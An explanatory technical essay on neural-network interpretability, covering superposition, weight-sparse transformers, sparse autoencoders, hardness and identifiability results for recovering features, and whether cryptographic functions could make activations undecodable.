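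Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open language models and concluded that all of them show strong superposition and match the toy model's predictions. Their results also agree with the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss falls as models and training data grow. These findings suggest that larger models perform better partly because their features interfere less with one another. The evidence is indirect because other mechanisms can also make loss fall as a power of model size.

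An early attempt to get readable neurons without extra width ran into this problem. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, which turns the weighted sum xᵢ of neuron i into

xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

A neuron with a large value suppresses the others. If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the rest have 0, that neuron outputs about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each outputs only 0.25. This favors putting a feature into one neuron instead of spreading it across several.

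More neurons came to respond to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicted text about as well as before. But Elhage and colleagues suspected that many other features the model needed for its performance no longer lined up with neurons and had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the new activations could miss those features and believe they had understood everything. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that lowering the average activity of neurons can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them.

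### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

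They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then carries the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so it seems feasible to examine them all.

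Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because nobody had used the error to find the circuit.

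Making a model sparser at a fixed total size produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and a lower loss. This agrees with the derivation above, in which extra width makes a network readable without adding connections. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues considered it unlikely that such models would ever reach the frontier, and suggested aiming for the level of GPT-3. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and according to Barez and colleagues this remains a challenge.

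The models were not fully monosemantic either. Concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in complex tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been too narrow, with thousands of channels where sparse autoencoders often have millions of directions. They also suggest that a small amount of superposition may benefit any network, in which case extra width would not remove it.

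Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. If this works on larger models, researchers could use a sparse model to explain a dense one without replacing it.

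### How readable the sparse networks are

Small circuits are only useful if they reflect how the network actually works. A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questioned the method for finding them. The replication tested the method on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method still found a circuit that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the circuit that chose the right pronoun.

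In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun even when a sentence mentioned two people of the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits always failed on these sentences, so the model could not have been using those circuits. The replication replaced removed parts with 0 instead of their average, which generally gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. Its author attributes the failures to the search rather than the sparse training. But the factor of 16 comes from a similar search, and nobody has shown that it would be as large with a stricter test.

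Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to 0, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to work reliably on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent.

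About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model, and 9.6 per cent passed in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In a dense model with the same architecture and training stories, 1.5 per cent passed, and in Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text, 0.4 per cent did. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter passed. A weight may fail because its function takes more than one short rule to describe, or because its effect is too small to measure well.

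### Many neurons, few active

Korznikov and colleagues measured more directly how much width a network needs to give each feature its own neuron. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on short children's stories. In the sparse ones, they kept only the K largest neuron activations in each layer and set the rest to 0. To test whether neurons were readable, they had a language model describe 100 of them from the texts that activated each one most, then use each description to pick out new texts that activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

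| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss. Width alone made little difference. The widest dense model had enough neurons but scored only slightly higher than the narrow ones, because without a limit on activity, nothing in training pushed each neuron toward a single meaning.

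The sparse model's layers also have eight times as many weights, because each neuron still has a full set of connections. The derivation allows a better tradeoff, but this design limits only how many neurons are active, not how many connections they have. Still, an eightfold increase in width is much less than one would expect if a dense neuron typically represented hundreds of features that each needed their own neuron.

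Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192, to see what happens to the extra neurons in a narrower network. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the response to a typical sparse neuron, and each dense neuron mixed contributions from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The weights of a dense neuron also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined. The superposition hypothesis predicts these results, but the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one and might have been organised differently if it had learned from text.

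Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the width in multiples of 256 and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this could make large readable models possible, since existing designs already enlarge their layers 8 to 64 times while using only part of them on each input. One obstacle is that in their widest models, with 16,384 neurons per layer and 8 active, almost 23 per cent of the neurons practically never switched on. The stories also use a small vocabulary and describe simple events, so the experiment can't show how much width a model would need for the rarer features of general text.

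Explaining a single behaviour may not require retraining the whole network to be monosemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of dense language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the directions that sparse autoencoders find. A few neurons can account for one behaviour even if each of them also does something unrelated on other text.

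## Whether the features can be found from activations

Readable networks take a lot of resources to build, so researchers usually take an ordinary model, record its activations and try to work out the features from them. This involves two tasks. Sparse recovery means finding which features are active on one input, and how strongly, when the feature directions are known. Dictionary learning means finding the list of directions, called a dictionary, from activations recorded on many inputs. Both tasks are NP-hard in general, but efficient algorithms exist for directions and data that meet certain conditions.

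### Finding the active features

Suppose a layer has 1,000 features with known directions, and five of them are active. The obvious method is to try every set of five directions and check whether some combination of strengths gives the observed activations. The number of sets is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10¹².

At a million checks per second, this takes about 95 days for a single input. With ten active features it takes about 8 billion years.

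*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) studies the general problem of finding, for any list of directions, any activations and a tolerance, the smallest set of directions with a weighted sum within that tolerance of the activations. The paper proves this is NP-hard using another NP-hard problem, which asks whether n people can each be included exactly once using teams from a list of permitted teams of three. Each person is represented by a neuron with an observed activation of 1, and each permitted team by a feature that adds 1 to its three neurons. Each neuron needs at least one active feature, so at least n/3 features must be active. Exactly n/3 are enough only if no two of them share a neuron, in which case the corresponding teams include everyone exactly once. A fast method for sparse recovery would therefore also solve the team problem quickly.

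Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, extend the hardness result to the case where strengths can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, shows that finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set smaller than about ln n times the minimum.

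These results concern the worst case, and the team puzzle is unusual. The number of active features is a third of the number of neurons, and two teams that share two members have directions that overlap by ⅔. For the problem to be hard, the number of active features also has to grow with the problem's size. If it stays at five, the number of possible sets of active features grows as m⁵, so even trying them all counts as efficient in theory.

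### Finding the directions

Tillmann's main theorem is about dictionary learning, the problem of choosing a fixed number of directions, and their strengths in each activation vector, to reproduce every vector exactly with as few nonzero strengths as possible in total. This is NP-hard even when there are only as many directions as neurons. In that case there is no superposition, and anyone who knew the directions could calculate the strengths by solving linear equations, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the directions. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, give an independent proof based on a different NP-hard problem.

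Tillmann also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the minimum, for any ε > 0. This factor grows faster than any power of log n. The result requires the slightly stronger assumption that some problems in NP take more than quasi-polynomial time (a little slower than polynomial).

However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, including data with no hidden features. Researchers hope that a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions, which could make the search much easier. The sparsest description also may not reveal the features. Tillmann points out that with as many directions as recorded inputs, one can use the activation vectors as the directions. Each input then needs only one direction, but the description explains nothing about the network.

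### When both tasks become easier

Nearly perpendicular directions make sparse recovery easy. Suppose again that five of 1,000 features are active, and that no two directions overlap by more than 0.1. Let s be the strength of the strongest active feature. The other four active features each change its reading by at most 0.1s, so its reading is at least 0.6s. An inactive feature's reading is at most 5 × 0.1s = 0.5s, so the largest reading must belong to an active feature.

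One can pick out that feature, subtract its contribution and take new readings of what remains. If each round also refits the strengths of all the features found so far, the same argument applies until all five are found. This version of matching pursuit takes 5,000 readings instead of 8.25 trillion checks.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) proves that an efficient algorithm can also find unknown directions, even when there are more features than neurons. The following example assumes 20 active features per input, strengths of 1 or −1, and overlaps of at most 0.01.

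1. Take the dot product of every two activation vectors. If the inputs have no active feature in common, this is a sum of 20 × 20 = 400 small overlaps. With random signs, the sum is typically no more than about 0.2. A shared feature adds 1 or −1.
2. Link every two inputs with a large dot product. The inputs that contain "French" form a densely linked group. Each input belongs to 20 such groups, so the algorithm examines links among three or more inputs to separate them.
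3. Within the "French" group, the activations vary far more along the direction for "French" than along any other. Find that direction.
4. Improve the estimates by alternately updating the strengths and the directions.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, which language models may not meet.

| Condition | Language models |
|---|---|
| Directions overlap by at most μ/√n, with μ small | Features that often occur together may have similar directions |
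| At most about √n/(μ log n) features are active | Sparse autoencoders typically use more |
| All features are about equally common | Some concepts are thousands of times more common than others |
| Strengths average 0 and are never close to 0 | Strengths are positive and can be arbitrarily small |
| Features do not occur together much more often than by chance | "Poodle" implies "dog" |

For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, √n/ln n is about 4. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, and it used about 36 directions per input. The gap is large, although the theorem leaves a constant unspecified and an autoencoder's count is not the network's own k.

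The first step requires the strengths to average 0. If all the strengths and overlaps were positive, the 400 overlaps could add up to 4 and hide a shared feature's contribution. Arora and colleagues have a second theorem without this requirement, but it covers only about n^(1/4) active features, or 10 for 10,000 neurons. Features that tend to occur together are also a problem. If one text in 1,000 mentions a dog, "poodle" and "dog" occur together 1,000 times as often as they would if they were independent.

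The algorithm is efficient only in theory. For a million features with 20 active, the formula for the number of inputs gives about 40 billion before constants, and comparing every pair of inputs takes about 10²¹ dot products. The algorithm's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if one fails, the guarantee is lost but it may still be possible to find the features. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods without guarantees often work in practice.

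### What a one-step encoder misses

A sparse autoencoder is trained to do both tasks at once, but its encoder takes only one step. O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder cannot always recover the strengths, even when a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one learned rule to every input instead of solving for each input's strengths separately.

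The proof uses the table of responses from the bound on linear decoding. Suppose an encoder returned the exact strengths for every combination of up to two features.

1. When feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, the encoder's weighted sum for it must be 1.
2. When feature 2 is also active at strength 1, this sum increases by the probe's response to feature 2. The correct value for feature 1 is still 1, so that response must be 0. The ReLU makes no difference, because the sum is positive.
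3. The same holds for every pair, so the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its rank is m, but a layer with n neurons allows a rank of at most n. With more features than neurons, this is impossible.

The theorem requires exact feature strengths on every allowed input. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that a one-step encoder can work on typical inputs. If small errors are acceptable, a wide enough layer also avoids the problem. So only experiments can show how much the gap matters.

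On artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, an iterative method's estimates of feature strength correlated over 10 per cent more closely with the true strengths than a sparse autoencoder's did. O'Neill and colleagues then replaced the encoder for GPT-2 with a network that has an extra hidden layer. A language model's descriptions of the resulting features predicted their activity with a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder. An iterative method also scored about 0.6, so the improvement may not come from more accurate recovery, though O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative method's score to poor training. Such scores are also weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Shi and colleagues report that on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored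 close to fully trained ones.

A better encoder can't help much if the learned directions are wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features by keeping an autoencoder's directions but replacing its encoder with an iterative method. This recovered the features less well than an iterative method that had learned its own directions, so the directions were the main problem.

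*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an iterative encoder with fixed directions closed most of the gap for the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. This is compatible with the earlier result, though the conclusions seem opposite. The experiment measured how well the model's predictions were preserved when the autoencoder's approximation replaced the activations, and wrong directions can still give a good approximation. The iterative encoder was over 100 times slower, at 13,000 tokens per second instead of 1.8 million.

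Learning the directions together with an iterative encoder has had mixed results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the autoencoder. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), autoencoders of this type approximated the activations of Gemma-2-2B better than one-step autoencoders but did worse in tests of whether a few of their features could identify a known concept.

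### Right directions, wrong strengths

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the best autoencoder in a simplified setting. The encoder and decoder share their weights, with no bias terms or sparsity penalty. The features are independent, and their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The best autoencoder recovers these directions exactly, but the feature strengths it returns are generally wrong.

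One example from Cui and colleagues has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, missing two of the three active features. The researchers conclude that autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features.

The encoder causes only part of this failure. With this layout, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activations as the true strengths, so no decoder can recover the true ones with certainty. Basis pursuit would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which still identifies the two strongest features in the right order. The one-step encoder also misses the second feature.

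Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery becomes exact as the chance that each feature is active approaches 0. With a fixed number of features, this means almost no input has more than one active feature. A small share of active features is not enough for exact recovery. If 20 of a million features are active on each input, the average feature is absent from 99.998 per cent of inputs, but its reading still has interference from the other features that are active.

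The assumptions limit how far these results apply to real autoencoders. Exact recovery requires that no two directions have a positive overlap, and at most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy this. Even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found does not meet this condition, because its neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31.

The missing sparsity penalty is a more serious problem, because without it an autoencoder with two directions per neuron, one positive and one negative, can copy any activations perfectly without finding any features. For the three features above, four such directions give no error, while the true directions reproduce two equally active features at only half their strength. The formula therefore cannot give the best solution for an autoencoder this wide unless something prevents copying. In practice, researchers prevent it with a sparsity penalty or a limit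 on the number of active directions.

### Features that usually occur together

Training can also favor an autoencoder that mixes features that don't interfere. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have perpendicular directions and strengths of 0 or 1, and an autoencoder has two directions but can use only one per input. It could learn a direction for each feature, or one direction for the combination and another for "December" alone.

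| Active features | Share of inputs | Squared error, separate directions | Squared error, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 8% | 1 | 0 |
| "Christmas" only | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| "December" only | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The average error is 0.08 with separate directions and 0.01 with the mixed one. To get an error as low with separate directions, the autoencoder would have to activate both when both features are present. This would raise the average number of active directions from 0.09 to 0.18. If the two features rarely occurred together, separate directions would be better.

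Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this conflict in general in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. The rate is the average number of active directions, and the distortion is the average squared error. Polysemanticity measures how far the learned directions are, on average, from the nearest true feature direction. They prove that a stricter limit on any one of the three never makes the limits on the other two easier to meet, because it leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. The stricter limit may also leave the other two no harder to meet.

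The calculation of rate plus distortion assumes perpendicular on-off features and learned directions that are simple sums of features. For a monosemantic autoencoder, the total equals the average number of active features, which is 0.18 in the example. Because the features are perpendicular, superposition does not cause the mixing of features. A wider layer in the original network would not change the incentive to mix them, but allowing more active directions or training on texts where the features occur separately would reduce it.

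Mencattini and colleagues also tested whether common interpretability scores show the trade-off that a true measure of polysemanticity must show. None clearly passed on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. Scores based on a language model's descriptions did worse than much simpler measures.

### When only one dictionary fits

All these results show ways in which an autoencoder can miss the features. They leave open whether the activations determine a single correct set of features at all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which they do. These are the same three researchers who proved the bounds on linear decoding. Their theorem has three premises:

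- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k of m fixed directions, with no negative strengths.
- No combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out.
- Every set of k features occurs together, with enough variety in the strengths that the inputs don't all fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. This is the richness condition.

Suppose a different dictionary also describes every activation vector exactly and meets the second premise for its own number of active features. It then needs at least k active features on some input, or at least 2k if it has fewer than m directions. No such dictionary can have both the same m and the same k.

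For example, suppose each input has one of three features, with directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The first and third directions are enough to describe every activation, since the second is proportional to their sum. But inputs with the second feature then need two active features instead of one.

The richness condition fixes the directions. If k = 2, the inputs with features 1 and 2 fill part of a plane, and those with features 1 and 3 fill part of another. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. Richness also explains why the theorem is consistent with the trade-off above. A mixed direction for "Christmas" and "December" saves effort only if the two features usually occur together and the autoencoder is allowed to make errors when they don't.

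Language models are unlikely to meet these premises exactly. No collection of texts contains every set of 20 features out of a million, and some sets are impossible, such as one with "poodle" but without "dog". Real autoencoders also leave some error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a version that allows small errors, in which two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same directions under certain conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness without a probability model of the features, but also limits how many features can be active on one input.

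A unique answer can still be hard to find. The theorem places no limit on computation or on how the strengths are estimated, so it is consistent with both Tillmann's hardness result and the limits of one-step encoders. It also doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than m directions, and m is unknown in practice.

To make the theory testable, Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem about dictionaries too small to hold every feature. If such a dictionary comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it still contains the most common features, provided that no feature is always accompanied by another. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees only on the order of 362 true features in a dictionary with 131,072 directions. In simulations, the dictionary recovered a much larger share.

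The theorem predicts that autoencoders of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share many features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70 per cent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,072 directions. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched across autoencoders trained on different texts, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

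Two directions counted as a match if their overlap was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. That is a loose standard for calling two features the same, but chance would give an overlap of only about 0.02. The agreement supports the theory but doesn't test its premises, since autoencoders could also agree because they share biases. Embedding models may also differ from models that generate text.

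Peng and colleagues also tested feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. The theory, when extended to features that imply one another, predicts that the general feature will return once the autoencoder is large enough. They found this pattern for a feature that detects the initial letter "a". But the general feature no longer vanished when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active directions as the largest ones. It had probably vanished because the limit on active directions was too tight, which also favours mixing "Christmas" with "December".

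## Whether cryptographic hardness prevents decoding of activations

Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features represented as directions that add together. A layer could instead encrypt a feature, as a message is encrypted. The activations would then determine the feature's value, but no efficient procedure could compute it from them. Marshall and Kirchner argue that this can happen in a network that uses all of its capacity, if certain cryptographic functions are as hard to reverse as they seem.

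### One-way functions

A one-way function h is easy to compute, but given h(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. NP-hardness, which only concerns the worst case, is not enough to guarantee this. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P = NP there are none, because it is easy to check a proposed x by computing h(x).

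One candidate uses remainders. Let p be a prime, and write gˣ mod p for the remainder after dividing gˣ by p. Choose g so that its powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1. With p = 23 and g = 5, the first six powers leave 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x from gˣ mod p, given g and p, which in this example means recovering 6 from 8.

Repeated squaring makes the remainder fast to compute. Dividing 5² by 23 leaves 2, so 5⁴ leaves 2² = 4, and 5⁶ leaves 4 × 2 = 8. If p has 2,048 binary digits, the calculation takes at most about 4,000 multiplications. The remainders vary too irregularly to guide a search for the exponent, and there are more than 10⁶¹⁶ exponents to try. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but for well-chosen primes nobody knows one that is efficient on an ordinary computer.

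For a given p and g, the hard cases cannot be rare. To find the exponent behind 8, one can multiply 8 by a random power of 5, such as 5³, which leaves 10 when divided by 23. The product is 80, which leaves 11. If an algorithm finds that 11 comes from the exponent 9, the exponent for 8 must be 9 − 3 = 6. An algorithm that worked for only 1 per cent of remainders could therefore solve any case in about a hundred tries on average, using a new random power each time.

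### The argument for undecodable layers

Marshall and Kirchner consider a network that takes p, g and x as inputs and outputs gˣ mod p. Their argument has four steps.

1. Such a network exists, because repeated squaring takes few operations.
2. If the code in the last layer is optimal, the layer keeps only what the task requires. For the inputs 23, 5 and 6, it holds the answer 8 and no other trace of the 6.
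3. Suppose an efficient decoder could recover x from this layer. Anyone who wanted the discrete logarithm of 8 could then write 8 in the layer's format and run the decoder.
4. The discrete logarithm problem is hard for typical x if one chooses p well. So no efficient decoder recovers x from the layer.

The decoder also has to know p and g, since 7²⁰ mod 23 is also 8. Once p and g are fixed, only one exponent from 1 to 22 gives 8, so the layer contains all the information about x. This differs from the interference in earlier examples, where two sets of features produced the same activations, so even unlimited computation could not tell them apart.

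This version still allows partial decoding. Raising 8 to the power (p − 1)/2 = 11 modulo 23 gives 1 if x is even and 22 if x is odd. The result is 1, so x is even, and anyone can compute this quickly.

Marshall and Kirchner therefore describe a variant in which the network performs public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. If every bit of the message is hard to recover on average, no efficient decoder can recover even one bit from the encrypted activations.

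RSA is a widely used public-key system whose public key consists of a product of two primes and an exponent. The toy key 55 and 3 encrypts the message 7 as 13, the remainder when 7³ = 343 is divided by 55. In *The Security of all RSA and Discrete Log Bits*, Håstad and Näslund prove that predicting any single bit of a random message from its encrypted form noticeably better than by guessing is as hard as breaking RSA entirely.

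The message has to be random because anyone who can guess it can check the guess. Someone who knows that the message is either 7 or 8 can encrypt both and see which one gives the ciphertext 13. Likewise, if a network has no random steps, anyone with its weights can run it on a suspected input and compare the activations. Encryption of this kind can therefore hide a feature such as "this text is in French" only from a reader who cannot guess the rest of the text.

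### Whether a trained network would do this

Marshall and Kirchner consider the function "very likely learnable" even for large p, but their argument requires only that the network exist. Experiments so far give little support to the claim that the function is learnable for large p. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on bases and exponents up to a million and moduli (p in the example) up to 100. It reached about 80 per cent accuracy with the best sampling method, after more than 500 million examples, and 13 per cent with uniformly sampled inputs.

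The model's accuracy on the modulus 23 and its multiples 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20 to 100 per cent within 25 rounds of training, which suggests that it had learned structure these moduli share. But a modulus of 23 allows only about 500 relevant combinations of base and exponent, few enough to store in a table, which would be impossible for a 2,048-bit prime. *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) reports that transformers failed to reach perfect accuracy on new examples of a task that looks easier, multiplying by a fixed secret number modulo a prime.

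The premise of an optimal code is also doubtful for trained networks. Storing 8 takes as many bits as storing 6, since each has 22 possible values. The last layer holds 8 because that is the answer, and optimality only prevents it from also keeping 6. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits can hold 65,536 bits. A 2,048-bit answer uses about 3 per cent of that, so the layer need not discard x.

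Transformers seem to keep traces of their whole input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. For example, the theorem implies that the prompts "5⁶ mod 23" and "7²⁰ mod 23" produce different last-layer activations in a trained transformer with probability 1, although an optimal code would make these activations identical because the prompts have the same answer.

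The proof treats the weights as random real numbers and requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover a plain ReLU. Under these assumptions, any two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same activations at initialization, and gradient steps do not change this. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts pair by pair in several language models and found no two with the same activations.

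With finite precision, the theorem can't hold for every long prompt. The 65,536 bits in the example are enough to identify about 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, so some longer prompts must share the same activations. More importantly, inputs can be hard to recover even when each one produces different activations. For a prime p with generator g, the function gˣ mod p gives a different value for each x from 1 to p − 1, yet it is the standard example of a function that is hard to reverse.

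### Recovering the text from earlier positions and layers

An interpreter can work from layers before the last one. In Marshall and Kirchner's network, the first layers must still represent the input x in some form so that later layers can compute the power. An interpreter who runs the network also already knows x, having supplied it, and only needs to learn what the network does with it.

Recovering the input is a problem for someone who sees only the activations, such as a server that receives them from a phone running the model's first layers. Nikolaou and colleagues give an efficient method that requires the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. In a standard language model, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. One can therefore try each possible first token until the activations match, keep that token, and repeat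 the search for the second.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt one token at a time takes at most about a million trials. Trying every combination of 20 tokens would take about 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and recovered all 100 test prompts exactly in an average of 28 seconds each. The method also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average.

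Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method that searches among continuous vectors and chooses a token only at the end. It recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Most errors in their experiments involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together, while the method almost always recovered words with more specific content.

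Recovering the text makes many features available at once, because anyone who has the text and the weights can rerun the network and obtain every value it computes, including those in layers they never saw. The same way of recovering text would also recover x, one group of digits at a time, from a transformer that computes gˣ mod p, as long as the activations at those digits' positions are available and distinct enough to compare.

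These results do not refute Marshall and Kirchner's argument as it applies to a single set of activations. With only the last token's activations, one can no longer check the prompt token by token, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

### The next layer as a decoder

A more general reply to the worry about undecodable features is that the network already contains a decoder for any feature that a later neuron computes. Suppose a neuron in a later layer is on exactly when the text is French. The part of the network between the current layer and that neuron computes the feature's value from the current activations. Anyone can copy this part and use it as a decoder, which takes no longer to run than the whole network. If the neuron is in the next layer, the decoder is one weighted sum and a ReLU.

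The hard part for an interpreter is therefore finding the decoder among the network's other computations and recognising what it detects. When the decoder takes several layers, the interpreter can also probe a later layer, where the network has already done most of the decoding. A feature that no simple probe finds in layer 10 may be easy to read in layer 15.

In Marshall and Kirchner's network, layers after the last one in the example could test whether the 8 is even or add it to another number. But they could not generally determine whether x is greater than half of p without solving a hard version of the discrete logarithm problem. For p = 23, they could store a table of all 22 logarithms, but for a large prime the table would be too large for any network to store. So the later layers also cannot recover the information that an interpreter cannot recover from this layer.

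The exponent x still affects the later layers. Changing x from 6 to 7 changes the answer from 8 to 17, along with everything that depends on the answer, so an experimenter who varied the input would correctly conclude that x matters. But the later layers use x only through gˣ mod p, which is readable. The reply works for features that the network computes separately, but not for every property of the input that influences the output.

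Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to make the distinction precise. They measure how much X helps a reader to predict Y if the reader can use only predictors from a family V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when the predictor sees X. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value. Let X be an RSA-encrypted message and Y one bit of the original message. Without X, the best predictor gives each value a probability of 50 per cent, so the surprise is 1 bit. If V contains every function, one of them decrypts the message, so the surprise falls to 0 and X provides 1 bit of information. If V contains only efficient algorithms without the private key, the surprise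 stays close to 1 bit and X provides almost no information.

Under this definition, computation can create usable information. Decrypting the message adds no information in the information-theoretic sense, but it makes the bit available to a reader who could not decrypt it. A layer of a network can do the same for later layers. Whether a layer "contains" a feature then depends on the family of functions used to read it. For understanding the network, the most relevant family is the set of functions that the rest of the network can compute. The 2026 paper *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* applies the same idea to comparisons between models, and notes that a representation can hold a great deal of information about a feature in a form too nonlinear for a given downstream model to use.

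### Running a decoder and finding one

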